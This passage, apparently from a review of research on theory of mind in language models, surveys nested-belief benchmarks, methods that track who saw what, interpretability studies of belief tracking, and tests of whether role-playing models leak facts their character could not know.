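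Wilson and colleagues wrote new stories in which the characters' views differed more, so that most partial chains led to a wrong answer. On questions with five nested beliefs, success fell from 80% on the old stories to 17% on the new ones, close to the 14% expected from guessing among seven options. Participants could reread the stories as they answered. In a second experiment, 15% succeeded without help, and 45% succeeded when given a large bonus, encouragement to take their time, and questions that built up to the hardest one. The design can't show which of these helped.

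### Counting the events behind a question

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned this criticism into a measure that testers can apply to any story. Its example is the question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four people witness the cake's last move and know that the others witnessed it, the respondent needs only that event to answer the question, despite its four layers of belief.

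To measure this, the tester asks about the layers in turn: what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on. For each, the tester finds the latest event that settles the answer. The *effective order* is the number of different events on the resulting list:

r = |{s₁, s₂, …, sₖ}|,

where k is the number of layers and sⱼ is the event that settles the first j of them. In the example, k is 4 and r is 1.

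In a different story, r rises to 4. All four people see the cake on the table, and then Dan leaves. The others watch the cake go into the fridge, and then Carol leaves. Amy and Ben put it in the cupboard, and then Ben leaves. Finally, Amy moves it to the oven.

| Layer | Event that settles it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Amy thinks | Amy moves the cake alone | oven |
| Amy thinks Ben thinks | Amy and Ben move it | cupboard |
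| Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks | The three watch it go into the fridge | fridge |
| Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks | All four see it on the table | table |

This question still has a shortcut. Dan thinks the cake is on the table, so a respondent who ignores the other three names gets it right. The writer could block this shortcut by having Dan secretly look through the window at the end and see the cake in the oven. Dan's own belief would change, but the correct answer would still be the table, because the others don't know that he looked. You and colleagues acknowledge that a high effective order does not rule out such coincidences and recommend checking for them separately.

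They then applied the measure to the hardest questions in three existing benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Layers | Average effective order | Separate event for every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 1,998 | 2 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM (location questions) | 3,298 | 2 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 120 | 4 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

Only three of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions depend on four separate events. In 85% of the 120, the answer matches either the object's real location or the answer to a version of the question with fewer layers of belief. Layers most often merge because two characters watched the same event together. In other cases, one character left before the other but the object didn't move in between, or a single statement in the story settled several layers at once.

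The audit also offers a simple explanation of how GPT-4 could do so well on Street and colleagues' sixth-order statements in early 2024 and so badly on Hi-ToM the year before. The sixth-order statements have three or four layers by the usual count and an average effective order of 2, and some stories state the nested belief outright. These figures are less certain than those for benchmarks with a program's record of the action, because a language model identified the events for this part of the audit.

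A question with a low effective order may still be hard in a long story with five characters and several lies, because the respondent must work out that one event determines the answer.

### What happens when every layer needs its own event

You and colleagues planned who would know what in their own benchmark, HOPTOM, before they wrote any text. They designed ten basic plots and wrote ten variants of each, with different names, objects and settings. They wrote each variant as both a narrative and a dialogue, making 200 texts. Each text has five *certified* questions, from first to fifth order, in which every layer needs a separate event, and four control questions that allow a lower-order shortcut. The plots include secret observers, people who are present but not paying attention, honest mistakes, lies, and people who learn late what somebody else knew.

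Four models answered in their own words, without extended thinking. On average, they got 73.5% of the first-order questions right and 20.0% of the fourth-order ones. GPT-6 Sol fell from 92.0% to 32.5%. The other three, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored between 14.5% and 17.0% on the fourth-order questions.

The slight rise to 21.9% at fifth order may come from how the stories are constructed. The event behind the deepest layer is always one of the earliest, so a model that names an early location has a better chance of being right. With only ten plots, a few awkward ones could also move the average at any order by several points.

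SimToM did not help on the benchmark as a whole, which includes the controls.

| Model | Chain-of-thought | SimToM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 59.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.1% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.7% | 40.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.6% | 40.7% |

This contrasts with its good results on Hi-ToM. The audit suggests a reason. One or two shared events settle most fourth-order questions there, so removing what the named characters missed often leaves the answer easy to find. In HOPTOM, the filtered text still contains events that one character saw without another knowing. This explanation is likely but untested, because the two studies also used different models and prompts.

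### Recording who saw whom

HOPTRACE, You and colleagues' own method, divides the work between a language model and a program. The model reads the story once and writes a list of records in order of time. Each record states a location, who learned of it, and who knew that the others had learned of it. When Liam secretly watches Owen, the record might be

Liam → Owen: safe.

The arrow means that Liam knows what Owen saw, but Owen doesn't know what Liam saw. People who watch openly together go into one group, without an arrow. A mark identifies a person who others wrongly believe was watching.

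The program then answers the questions. It finds where Owen thinks Liam thinks the letter is by working back from the latest record. The record above doesn't lead from Owen to Liam, so the program skips it and reaches the moment when both men saw the letter in the drawer. If the colleague later tells Owen about Liam, the model adds the record "Owen → Liam: safe". Neither man changes his mind about where the letter is, but the program now finds the new record first and answers "the safe".

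The program searches the whole list separately for each layer. Stepping back from one character's own belief to the next instead can lead to the wrong event, and doing so lowered average accuracy by 39.9 points. Replacing the groups and arrows with a plain list of who was involved lowered it by 23.5 points.

The table compares methods on the certified questions about the narratives, averaged over the four models.

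| Method | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 90.3 | 62.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 | 55.2 |
| TimeToM | 72.5 | 67.5 | 45.8 | 48.3 | 42.5 | 55.3 |
| RecToM | 74.5 | 64.8 | 49.0 | 45.0 | 41.3 | 54.9 |
| HOPTRACE | 91.8 | 67.0 | 72.8 | 70.3 | 81.0 | 76.6 |

HOPTRACE does about as well as the best of the other methods on first- and second-order beliefs, and far better from third order on. It also used only about 4,200 tokens per story, compared with 86,000 for TimeToM and 165,000 for RecToM, which both start again for each question. But You and colleagues designed HOPTRACE and the HOPTOM benchmark around the same kind of record, so the benchmark favours their method.

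On Hi-ToM, HOPTRACE scored between 81.9% and 87.6%, depending on the model. This may be close to the highest score possible. Hi-ToM contains every question twice, in two prompt formats, and for 138 of its 600 questions the two copies have different answers in the key. If testers mark each copy against its own answer, a model that gives both copies the same answer can score at most 88.5%. Lei and colleagues' perfect scores suggest that their 400 questions had a more consistent key. In You and colleagues' runs, RecToM averaged only 72.0% on Hi-ToM.

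### Extended thinking and the human comparison

The fall to 20.0% occurred when models answered without extended thinking. When You et al. turned extended thinking on, direct answers averaged 60.5% at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth, while HOPTRACE reached 83.2% and 85.8%. The 20.0% figure therefore understates what current models can do, since extended thinking alone improves it about threefold.

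The answer format also greatly affected one model. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 34.0% on the questions about the narratives when it had to produce the answers itself, and 92.4% when it chose from seven options. With options, GPT-6 Sol gained three points, Gemini 3 Flash gained ten and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost six. You and colleagues point out that options provide cues and allow elimination. But the wrong options are not easy to eliminate, because they can include the object's real location and the answers to shorter versions of the question. Claude Opus 5.5 could therefore evidently recognise most of the answers it failed to produce.

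People found the questions hard too. Twenty participants in an online survey read three of the stories and could not reread them while answering. They got 33.3% of the certified questions right overall, with 58.3% at first order and 6.7% at fourth. They scored 41.7% on the fourth-order controls, so they benefited from shortcuts when a story contained them. These figures don't show that models are better than people at these questions, because the models had access to the text while answering. Wilson and colleagues' participants, who could reread, also mostly failed at five layers, and fewer than half succeeded even with help and a large bonus.

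To make the stories hard, You and colleagues mixed other changes in among the important events, so that stepping backwards through the story would not work. People seldom need to keep four layers of belief apart in ordinary life. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people may sometimes get by following only part of the chain, though they consider this a poor strategy when the full chain matters. They also conjecture that skilled writers lead readers through a complicated plot one step at a time. HOPTOM leaves out beliefs that a character must infer from clues, and people who only half trust what they hear.

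### Weak understanding of minds or a long lookup

A model might fail a fourth-order question because it doesn't grasp that people can be wrong about one another's beliefs, or it might grasp this but lose track of the events. Several of the results favour the second explanation. Extended thinking, which gives a model room to search, tripled the fourth-order score. When the models searched the records themselves, following the program's rules, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well as the program, but the other two fell to 29.2% and 34.4%.

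The wrong answers often look like the result of a search that stopped early. You et al. studied two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, whose internal workings they could examine. On fourth-order questions, 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen's matched the answer to a shorter version of the question. They then blocked the models from using particular paragraphs when answering. For errors of this type, blocking the paragraph that answers the shorter question usually had the largest effect, while blocking the one that answers the full question had almost no effect.

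Long lookups can explain only part of the difficulty, however. The four models got more than a quarter of the first-order questions wrong when they answered directly, even though those questions involve only one belief. HOPTRACE's mistakes also begin before the search. On the 90 questions about the original plots, the program scored 73.1% with the models' records and 100% with correct ones. The gap comes from the models' errors about who saw what and who knew about it, which first-order tests also require them to judge. The perfect score means little by itself, because the answer key follows the same rules as the program.

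HOPTOM's controls can't separate the two explanations, because they shorten the search but still involve beliefs. A better control would keep the search and replace the beliefs with copies of a list. For example, Dan keeps a list, Carol has a copy of Dan's list, Ben has a copy of Carol's copy, and Amy has a copy of Ben's. Each person updates their copy at a different time, and the model must give an entry from Amy's copy. A model that fails on the copies as often as on the beliefs has trouble with the search. If it fails only on the beliefs, the problem is more likely to be how it reasons about people.

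## Finding the step at which a model fails

Suppose Owen moves Liam's letter to the safe while Liam is out, and a model answers that Liam will look for it there. The model may have gone wrong at any of four steps, and a tester can check each one.

| Step | Possible mistake | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the text | The model thinks Owen is the one who went out | Ask who went out and who moved the letter |
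| State tracking | It loses track of who is in the office | Ask who was there when the letter moved |
| Judging access | It assumes that Liam saw the move | Ask whether Liam saw it |
| Inferring the belief | It knows that Liam missed the move but still gives the real location | Say that Liam missed the move and repeat the question |

The first three checks can mislead, because a model may answer a separate question correctly and then fail to use that answer in the original question. A stronger method is to give the model the correct result of one step and repeat the original question. If the model now answers correctly, the mistake came at that step or earlier. Jung and colleagues tested the access step this way by giving models correct lists of who had perceived each event.

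Researchers can also look for the mistake in the model's written reasoning. Jeon and Lee examined 50 wrong answers on ToMi. Four fifths misdescribed the character's perspective, and the rest left out a necessary step, such as a character's exit, often on second-order questions. Counts like these are hard to compare between studies because researchers define the categories differently. For example, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) uses one category, "state tracking error", for both confusing the order of events and forgetting that a character has a limited view. The table above treats these as separate steps.

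### Letting a program keep the record

Yi and colleagues built PDDL-Mind to separate these steps. It uses the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation for describing a situation and the actions that can change it. The procedure has four stages:

1. The language model translates the opening scene into a list of facts, for example that Karen is in the kitchen.
2. The model translates the story into a list of actions, for example that Karen opens the microwave.
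3. An ordinary program carries out the actions in order and records the result of each.
4. The model answers the question from this record.

The program follows a *domain file* that the researchers wrote by hand. The file lists the preconditions of each type of action, which must hold before the action can happen, and its effects. For example, Karen can open the microwave only if she is in the kitchen with it, and once she opens it, she has seen everything inside. When somebody speaks, everyone present has heard the remark. The program skips any action whose preconditions don't hold. In the final stage, the model receives the list of actions and, after each one, the objects the person has seen and the remarks they have heard.

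The table compares PDDL-Mind with chain-of-thought on two tests set in simulated households, MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM, and on the conversations in FANToM. Each cell shows the percentage of correct answers with chain-of-thought, followed by the percentage with PDDL-Mind.

| Questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA, all | 61.4 → 88.3 | 69.4 → 90.9 | 54.2 → 74.5 |
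| MMToM-QA, belief | 85.3 → 91.0 | 93.3 → 92.7 | 70.6 → 80.3 |
| MMToM-QA, goal | 43.5 → 85.7 | 51.5 → 89.0 | 42.0 → 68.7 |
| MuMA-ToM, all | 41.8 → 88.8 | 58.6 → 88.6 | 58.9 → 78.0 |
| FANToM, single questions | 45.3 → 78.5 | 40.5 → 79.3 | 46.4 → 80.0 |

Most of the improvement on MMToM-QA came from questions about what the person wants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 37.5 points on these and nothing on the belief questions, which it already answered well.

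The improvement on MuMA-ToM may be smaller than it looks. GPT-4o's starting score was 41.8%, but in the results of Liao and colleagues the same model averaged about 64% without any special method. Measured from that score, the gain would be 25 points instead of 47.

Comparisons with people also need care. Yi and colleagues give a human score of 82.5% on MMToM-QA, and GPT-4o with PDDL-Mind exceeds it. But Liao and colleagues report human scores for belief and goal questions that average 93%. Yi and colleagues also treat the human score of 87.5% on FANToM as an average over single questions, but it is a joint score. People scored higher on single questions, so GPT-4o is further behind them than the paper suggests.

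### What each part of the method adds

Yi and colleagues also tested two reduced versions with GPT-4o. In the first, the model wrote its own domain file. In the second, it used the ready-made file to list the actions, but no program carried them out. The FANToM scores in this comparison exclude the belief questions, so the full method's score differs slightly from the one above.

| Version | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | FANToM |
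|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes its own domain file | 74.9 | 78.9 | 69.7 |
| Ready-made file, no program | 77.4 | 79.6 | 74.7 |
| Full method | 88.3 | 88.8 | 80.0 |

Having GPT-4o list the actions formally, without the program, raised its score by 16 points on MMToM-QA and 38 on MuMA-ToM compared with chain-of-thought. Adding the program raised the scores by another 11 and 9 points. GPT-4o wrote the list itself, so it could evidently read the stories well enough when it had to write out each event in a fixed form. It was less reliable at tracking the consequences of those events. It scored only 36.0% on MMToM-QA with an earlier method that left it to track the changing situation itself.

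The researchers then read 40 of the full method's remaining errors, 20 from each household test. In 13 of them, the record was wrong or incomplete. In one story, David opens a kitchen cabinet, closes it and turns to the next. The model had classified the first cabinet as a place instead of an object, so the preconditions for opening it failed and the record did not show that David had looked into any cabinet.

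In the other 27 cases, the record was correct but the model drew the wrong conclusion from it. For example, GPT-4o inferred that Karen wanted the chips she had left in the microwave. With the full method, about 12% of all answers were still wrong. If two thirds of those were due to reasoning errors, then reasoning errors affected about 8% of the questions.

### Do these benchmarks mainly measure state tracking?

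Yi and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks penalise models mainly for unreliable reading and state tracking, and much less for poor reasoning about beliefs. They suggest that benchmark designers run the same procedure on their own tests. If a model answers nearly every question correctly once a program keeps the record, the test mostly measures reading and tracking. Any questions it still gets wrong are better evidence of a failure to reason about minds.

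The main objection is that the program works out what each person has perceived as well as the state of the world, because the domain file has "seen" and "heard" built in. Many researchers consider working out what someone has perceived to be part of theory of mind, and a list of everything Karen has seen is close to a story filtered for Karen. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a model fails because it loses track of the chips or because it doesn't infer that Karen saw them. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that the gains may partly reflect how well their domain file fits the tests.

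The version in which the model wrote its own domain file partly answers the objection, because it achieved about half of the full method's gain on MMToM-QA and about four fifths on MuMA-ToM. The hand-made file therefore cannot be responsible for all of the gain. But a file written by the model may also record what people see and hear. A more decisive experiment would keep the program's record of where everything is and remove only the "seen" and "heard" lists. If the scores stayed high, state tracking would be the main difficulty, but if they fell, much of the gain would have come from the lists.

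The lists may also make some goal questions too easy. The question about Karen offered two answers, a bag of chips and a remote control. The chips were on the list of things she had seen and the remote control was not. A model could answer correctly by choosing the object missing from the list, without considering what people do when they find something they want. GPT-4o still answered incorrectly, but the same rule could explain some of its correct answers.

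The results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's. Most of these models' errors arose before the final inference, while the models were working out what had happened and who had perceived it. It is still unknown how many of those errors were about who had perceived what.

### Writing out every character's beliefs

A correct answer can also hide a mistake, because one question tests only a small part of what a model has understood. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, May 2026) presents a benchmark in which models write out the beliefs of everyone in a story. It uses 895 short stories from ToMBench, including false-belief stories, hints, social blunders and jokes.

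The test has two stages. In the first, the model lists the facts of the story, each character's beliefs about them, and characters' beliefs about one another's beliefs. In the second, it receives a finished list and labels every entry in seven ways:

- how deeply the belief is nested,
- whether it is true, false or unknown,
- whether it is private, shared by some characters or known to all,
- whether the text states it or the reader must infer it,
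- what it is about, such as a location or an emotion,
- how the character came to hold it, for example by seeing or being told,
- whether a special context applies, such as deception.

The reference lists contain 22,343 entries. The researchers scored the first stage by F1, comparing each model's list with the reference list. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 61.6, and Llama 3.1 8B lowest, at 37.2. Models identified plain facts much more easily than characters' beliefs about them. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.5 on facts and 52.9 on first-order beliefs, while Mistral Small scored 86.1 and 42.3.

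In the second stage, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest overall accuracy, at 86.0%. The label for who knows something was among the hardest, with scores between 56% and 75%. Always answering "private" would score 50%. Models had particular trouble with knowledge that only some characters share. Qwen3 32B recognised 8% of these cases, while Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 78%. The other weak category was whether a belief is stated or inferred, with scores from 54% to 89%. Several models labelled beliefs as stated when the reader had to infer them.

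Ordinary questions about a story can miss errors in a model's account of what the characters believe. In one story, Xiao Gang and Zhang Wei find a shirt in a box. Zhang Wei leaves, and Xiao Gang moves the shirt to a drawer. Llama 3.3 70B answered all six questions about the story correctly, including that Xiao Gang expects Zhang Wei to look in the box. But in its list of beliefs, it wrote that Xiao Gang thinks Zhang Wei knows about the move, which contradicts that answer. Bawatneh and colleagues asked for the list and the answer separately, so the list doesn't show how the model reached its answer, but the contradiction suggests that the model didn't keep consistent track of who knew what.

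Gemma 3 27B showed the opposite pattern, ranking second of nine models at listing beliefs but last at answering the ordinary questions, with 54.0% correct.

The low scores for listing beliefs should be treated with caution because language models both wrote the reference lists and judged the answers against them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, but it scored only 72.9 when the researchers compared its lists for 21 other stories with lists written by people. GPT-5 decided which entries matched, and it agreed with human judges 88% of the time. When Llama 3.3 70B did the matching instead, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, though the order of the models hardly changed.

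The basic instructions may also leave unclear which beliefs the reference list will include. On the 21 stories, Llama 3.3 70B scored 45.5 with these instructions and 67.5 with fuller instructions and two worked examples. The main test used only the basic instructions. The difference between scores on facts and beliefs is better evidence than the overall score, although facts are also easier to match because a model can copy them from the story.

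### Following a belief through the layers of a model

The studies described so far infer a model's mistakes from what it writes, while other researchers examine the calculations behind its answers. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each passing its results to the next. In *causal mediation*, researchers run a model on two slightly different texts and copy what it computed at one internal point from one run into the other. If the answer changes as they predicted, it depends on information carried at that point.

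*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) applies this method mainly to Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers. In one of the paper's stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither knows what the other did. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains.

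They found that the model looks up the answer in stages:

1. It marks each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story.
2. Where the drink appears in the text, it stores the drink's mark together with those of the person and container.
3. When it reads the question, it uses the marks for Carla and the cup to find the matching entry, which gives "second drink".
4. It then uses "second drink" to find the word "coffee".

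The researchers call this pattern a *lookback*, because the model goes back to an earlier part of the text for information it needs later.

The clearest evidence for the last two stages comes from a second story, in which Carla goes first and fills the cup with tea. Prakash and colleagues took the model's state just before it answered in the tea story and copied it into the coffee story. When they copied it from layers after the 56th, the model answered "tea", so it had already retrieved the word by then. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer". Beer is the wrong answer in both stories, but it is the first drink in the coffee story, so the state in those layers must have encoded the position "first drink" rather than the word "tea".

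A further lookback handles whether one character can see what another does. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model marks this relation and later uses it to retrieve information about Carla, so it treats Bob as knowing about the coffee. When Prakash and colleagues copied the model's processing of that sentence from a story where Bob can see Carla into one where he can't, the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. They are less sure exactly what the model retrieves at this stage, because this can't be determined from a story with only two characters.

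They found the same mechanism in a larger Llama model and in Qwen2.5-14B. With three characters, all three models could still answer when nobody saw anyone else, but none could answer consistently once the story specified who could see whom. The models therefore failed at judging access while the basic lookup still worked, which fits OmniToM's finding that models are weak on the labels for who knows something.

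The evidence covers only very simple stories. The text stated who could see whom, the instructions explained how characters form beliefs, and the researchers analysed only stories whose questions the model answered correctly. In the main stories, a character could be ignorant but never mistaken, because nothing changed after a container was filled. Preliminary tests on BigToM, which includes false beliefs, suggested a similar mechanism, although the model encoded the information differently there.

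### False beliefs, old photographs and copied lists

Sahin and colleagues went on to investigate whether a model handles false beliefs with machinery used only for minds. They studied Qwen2.5-14B and repeated some of the work on Gemma 2 27B. In one false-belief story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and Bob moves the truck to Juniper Lane. They compared this with two tasks that have the same structure:

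- A photographer takes a picture of the truck on Elm Avenue before Bob moves it, and the model must say where the picture shows the truck.
- A short Python program changes a list after making a copy of it, and the model must say what the copy contains.

In each task, a belief, a photograph or a copy of a list preserves an earlier state that is now out of date. The researchers also wrote matching versions in which the record is up to date because Alice sees the move, the photographer arrives after it, or the program gives the list a second name instead of copying it.

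They measured the effect of each of the model's 1,920 *attention heads*, the components that carry information from earlier parts of a text to the part being processed. One group, in the middle to later layers, responded to whether the belief, photograph or list was out of date. A later group retrieved the answer. In the first group's task, the heads' effects were similar for all three kinds of content. Across all the heads, the correlation was 0.76 between beliefs and photographs and 0.87 between beliefs and code, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

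The signal also transferred between tasks. Sahin and colleagues measured how the relevant heads' output differed between old and up-to-date photographs, then added that difference while the model was reading about beliefs. This shifted the model's preference between the two locations as strongly as a signal taken from the belief stories themselves. A signal taken from code had about three quarters of that effect. The belief signal transferred less well to code, where it had only 36% of the code signal's effect, so the model uses a shared mechanism for these tasks but not in exactly the same way.

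The outdated location always came first in the stories, so the heads might have been responding to word order. The researchers checked this with code in which the correct answer was always in the same position, and the effect remained almost as strong.

In a separate experiment, removing the signal for "out of date" while the model read false-belief stories made the heads that retrieve the answer attend more to the truck's current location than to its old one. But the model's accuracy fell only from 97% to 94%. Adding the signal to true-belief stories lowered accuracy more, from 93% to 64%. The signal influences the answer, but other parts of the model evidently contribute too.

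These results suggest that the two models solve simple false-belief stories largely with a general method for handling outdated information. They are evidence against simple memorisation, since remembering a Sally-Anne story would not help with a Python list. The models may still have a process specific to beliefs, because the researchers found a shared mechanism but did not rule out others. In people, brain-imaging studies have found a region that responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, though the interpretation of this finding is disputed. The language-model study used only three story templates and did not test nested beliefs or beliefs that change several times.

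Testers can narrow down why a model fails a false-belief story, without looking inside the model, by pairing the story with one about a photograph of the same scene. The photograph is out of date if the scene changed after someone took it, but a character's belief, say Alice's, is out of date only if she also missed the change. A model that fails both stories probably has trouble with outdated information in general. If it fails only the story about Alice, the more likely cause is a mistake about what she saw or what she would conclude from it.

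## Speaking and acting within a character's limits

A model can correctly state that Liam did not see Owen move the letter to the safe but then, speaking as Liam, ask Owen why it is there. Researchers will miss this mistake if they only ask the model what Liam knows. To find it, they have the model predict what an uninformed person will do, speak as that person, or work with a partner who knows less than the model.

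### A buyer who cannot see the mould

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, a paper published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, built a benchmark of 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions:

- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
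- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
- Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The reader of the story has to infer that Mary can't see into the can. Language models wrote 3,600 such stories about everyday situations, including second-hand sales and locked phones. Gu and colleagues kept only those in which three annotators accepted every part. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the stronger models. Guessing would give 50%.

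| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-5, the newest of these models, almost always answered correctly that the buyer was unaware, but it rated the purchase unreasonable more than half the time. Correctly filtering out what the buyer had not observed would make the behaviour question easy, because without the mould the story is about a woman buying chips. Judgement scores far below 50% mean that a model regularly rated an action unreasonable because of a hidden defect that the character could not have known about.

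Step-by-step reasoning helped only a little. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox to the community garden. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and call animal control, but its reasoning did not address whether the neighbour knew about the snake. Reminding the model of its own answer about awareness helped more. When Gu and colleagues put that answer into the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to 96.9% on behaviour and 84.1% on judgement, and GPT-4o reached 82.8% and 42.2%.

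SimpleToM lacks true-belief controls. The person is unaware in every story, so a model that always answers "no" to the awareness question gets a perfect score. This may have inflated some scores. Llama 3.2 1B scored 91.8% on awareness, while the larger 3B version scored 62.1%. The judgement question is also slightly ambiguous, since "reasonable" could refer to the outcome of the purchase rather than to what Mary knew. Gu and colleagues report, however, that people answer the three questions more consistently than models do.

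### A missing ability or an unused one

In October 2026, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* considered two explanations for the gap. Models might lack some of the reasoning that leads from a belief to a prediction, or they might have the relevant knowledge but use it inconsistently. The researchers gave three small open models different kinds of help and measured how much their scores recovered.

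Without help, Llama 3.1 8B answered 99.4% of SimpleToM's awareness questions correctly, but only 28.9% of its behaviour questions. Reminding it of the character's mental state raised the behaviour score to 63.2%. The researchers also tried *test-time training*, which briefly adjusts a few added parameters on an answered question before each test question, then resets them. Training alone raised the score to 37.1%, and adding the reminder raised it to 69.7%, so most of the gain came from the reminder.

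These gains suggest that much of the ability was unused, but they don't prove it, because, as the researchers point out, help can supply information the model didn't have. Help that improved behaviour also didn't always improve judgement. When Llama saw an answered question from a similar story, its behaviour score rose to 66.0%, but its judgement score fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. On DynToM, a benchmark about mental states that change over several scenes, the researchers gave the models tables of the correct mental states. Qwen 2.5 7B still scored only 42.2%, and Llama 22.0%.

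The size of the gap also depends on how testers run the benchmark. Gu and colleagues reported 54.6% on judgement for Llama 3.1 8B, more than twice the 26.2% in the later study. The largest model in the later study has 20 billion parameters, so its results may not apply to the leading models.

### Characters who repeat what they could not hear

In video games and simulations, a program often records what each character can see, hear and understand, and passes that record to a language model that speaks as one of them. The model therefore receives facts that its character doesn't know. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether those facts appear in the character's dialogue. Psychologists use the term "curse of knowledge" when people struggle to set aside what they know while reasoning about somebody who knows less.

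In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. A character who speaks no Spanish overhears them, and a companion asks what the mechanics said. The character should admit to not understanding. If the reply mentions a mirror or the warehouse, the model probably used information the character didn't understand, though it might have guessed.

To measure guessing, Zhang gave each of the 480 scenes a twin that differs only in the hidden fact. For example, somebody says out of earshot that the glove is in the church, and in the twin that the broom is in the stairwell. A reply counts as using a fact if it names the object or the place. The measure is

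net use = % of replies naming the scene's own fact − % naming the twin's fact.

If 70% of replies name the scene's own fact and 3% name the twin's, net use is 67 percentage points. A character who always guesses "the church" raises net use in one scene and lowers it equally in its twin, so the guesses cancel out. Guessing was rare. When Zhang replaced the speech with meaningless noise, only 0.3% of replies named the hidden fact.

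The first study used 288 of the scenes and 11 open-weight models with up to 40 billion parameters. Net use was 66.7 points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72.2 points for speech the character couldn't hear. Every model leaked by more than 45 points in both cases. Gemma-4-31B, speaking for a character who had heard nothing, reported "Some drunken rambling about losing a glove in a sewer".

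Most models could usually identify the limits they broke when Zhang asked them separately, out of character, whether the character could hear and understand the speech. Ten of the 11 answered correctly for at least 87% of the foreign-language scenes, and nine did so for unheard speech. In the foreign-language scenes that these ten models judged correctly, the leak was 68.4 points, about the same as overall. Misjudging the character's limits explains part of the leak for the others. GLM-4.7-Flash, for instance, always answered that the character understood the foreign language.

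Net use was still 52.7 points when the companion asked only whether the character had caught what was said, without asking for the content. It remained at 47.8 and 54.5 points when a single word no longer counted as a leak and a reply had to name both the object and the place.

A second study added actions the character couldn't see and private messages the character couldn't read. Net use was 60.6 points for the actions and 72.0 for the messages. When four of the models had to choose between two places to search, changing the hidden fact also shifted their choices by 49 to 63 points.

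Zhang suggests that models learned this habit from fiction, which often translates foreign speech for the reader and describes things the characters don't notice. In support of this, models leaked only slightly less when they wrote the line as the scene's author (76 and 81 points) than when they played the character (82 and 87 points on the same prompts). The experiment didn't examine the models' training or internal workings, so the explanation is still a conjecture.

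Stating plainly what the character doesn't know, which is the basis of the prompting method PICTURE, helped less here than it had with questions about stories. Stating that the character didn't speak the language lowered the leak by 32.7 points, but six models still had leaks of 39 to 69 points. Extended thinking didn't change the average leak for speech in a language the character didn't know. For unheard speech, it lowered the leak by 8.5 points, almost entirely because of one model, Qwen3.8-27B.

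### Leading models and the format of the scene

Five of the six proprietary models rarely leaked. The first two columns of figures in the table give net use in the first study. The last two give the results for unheard speech when Zhang replaced four features of the second study's simpler prompt with the first study's versions: the instructions, the character description, the layout of the scene data and the companion's question.

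| Model | Unknown language | Unheard speech | Simpler prompt | Four features replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open-weight) | 71.2 | 78.3 | 6.2 | 67.2 |

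The proprietary models did not achieve this by refusing to talk, since they used the content of the speech in about 99% of replies when the character could understand it. These models ran at their lowest reasoning settings. When Zhang raised the setting for Claude Sonnet 5.5, its leak for unknown languages fell from 26.0 to 3.0 points.

Small changes in format had large effects on two open-weight models that otherwise did well. Gemma-4-31B's leak rose from 0 to 62 points when only the layout of the scene data changed, and from 0 to 96 on a new set of scenes. The character description alone raised Qwen3.8-27B's leak from 9 to 68 points. A tester who tried only the simpler prompt would have concluded that both models stay within a character's limits.

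### Giving the model only the character's view

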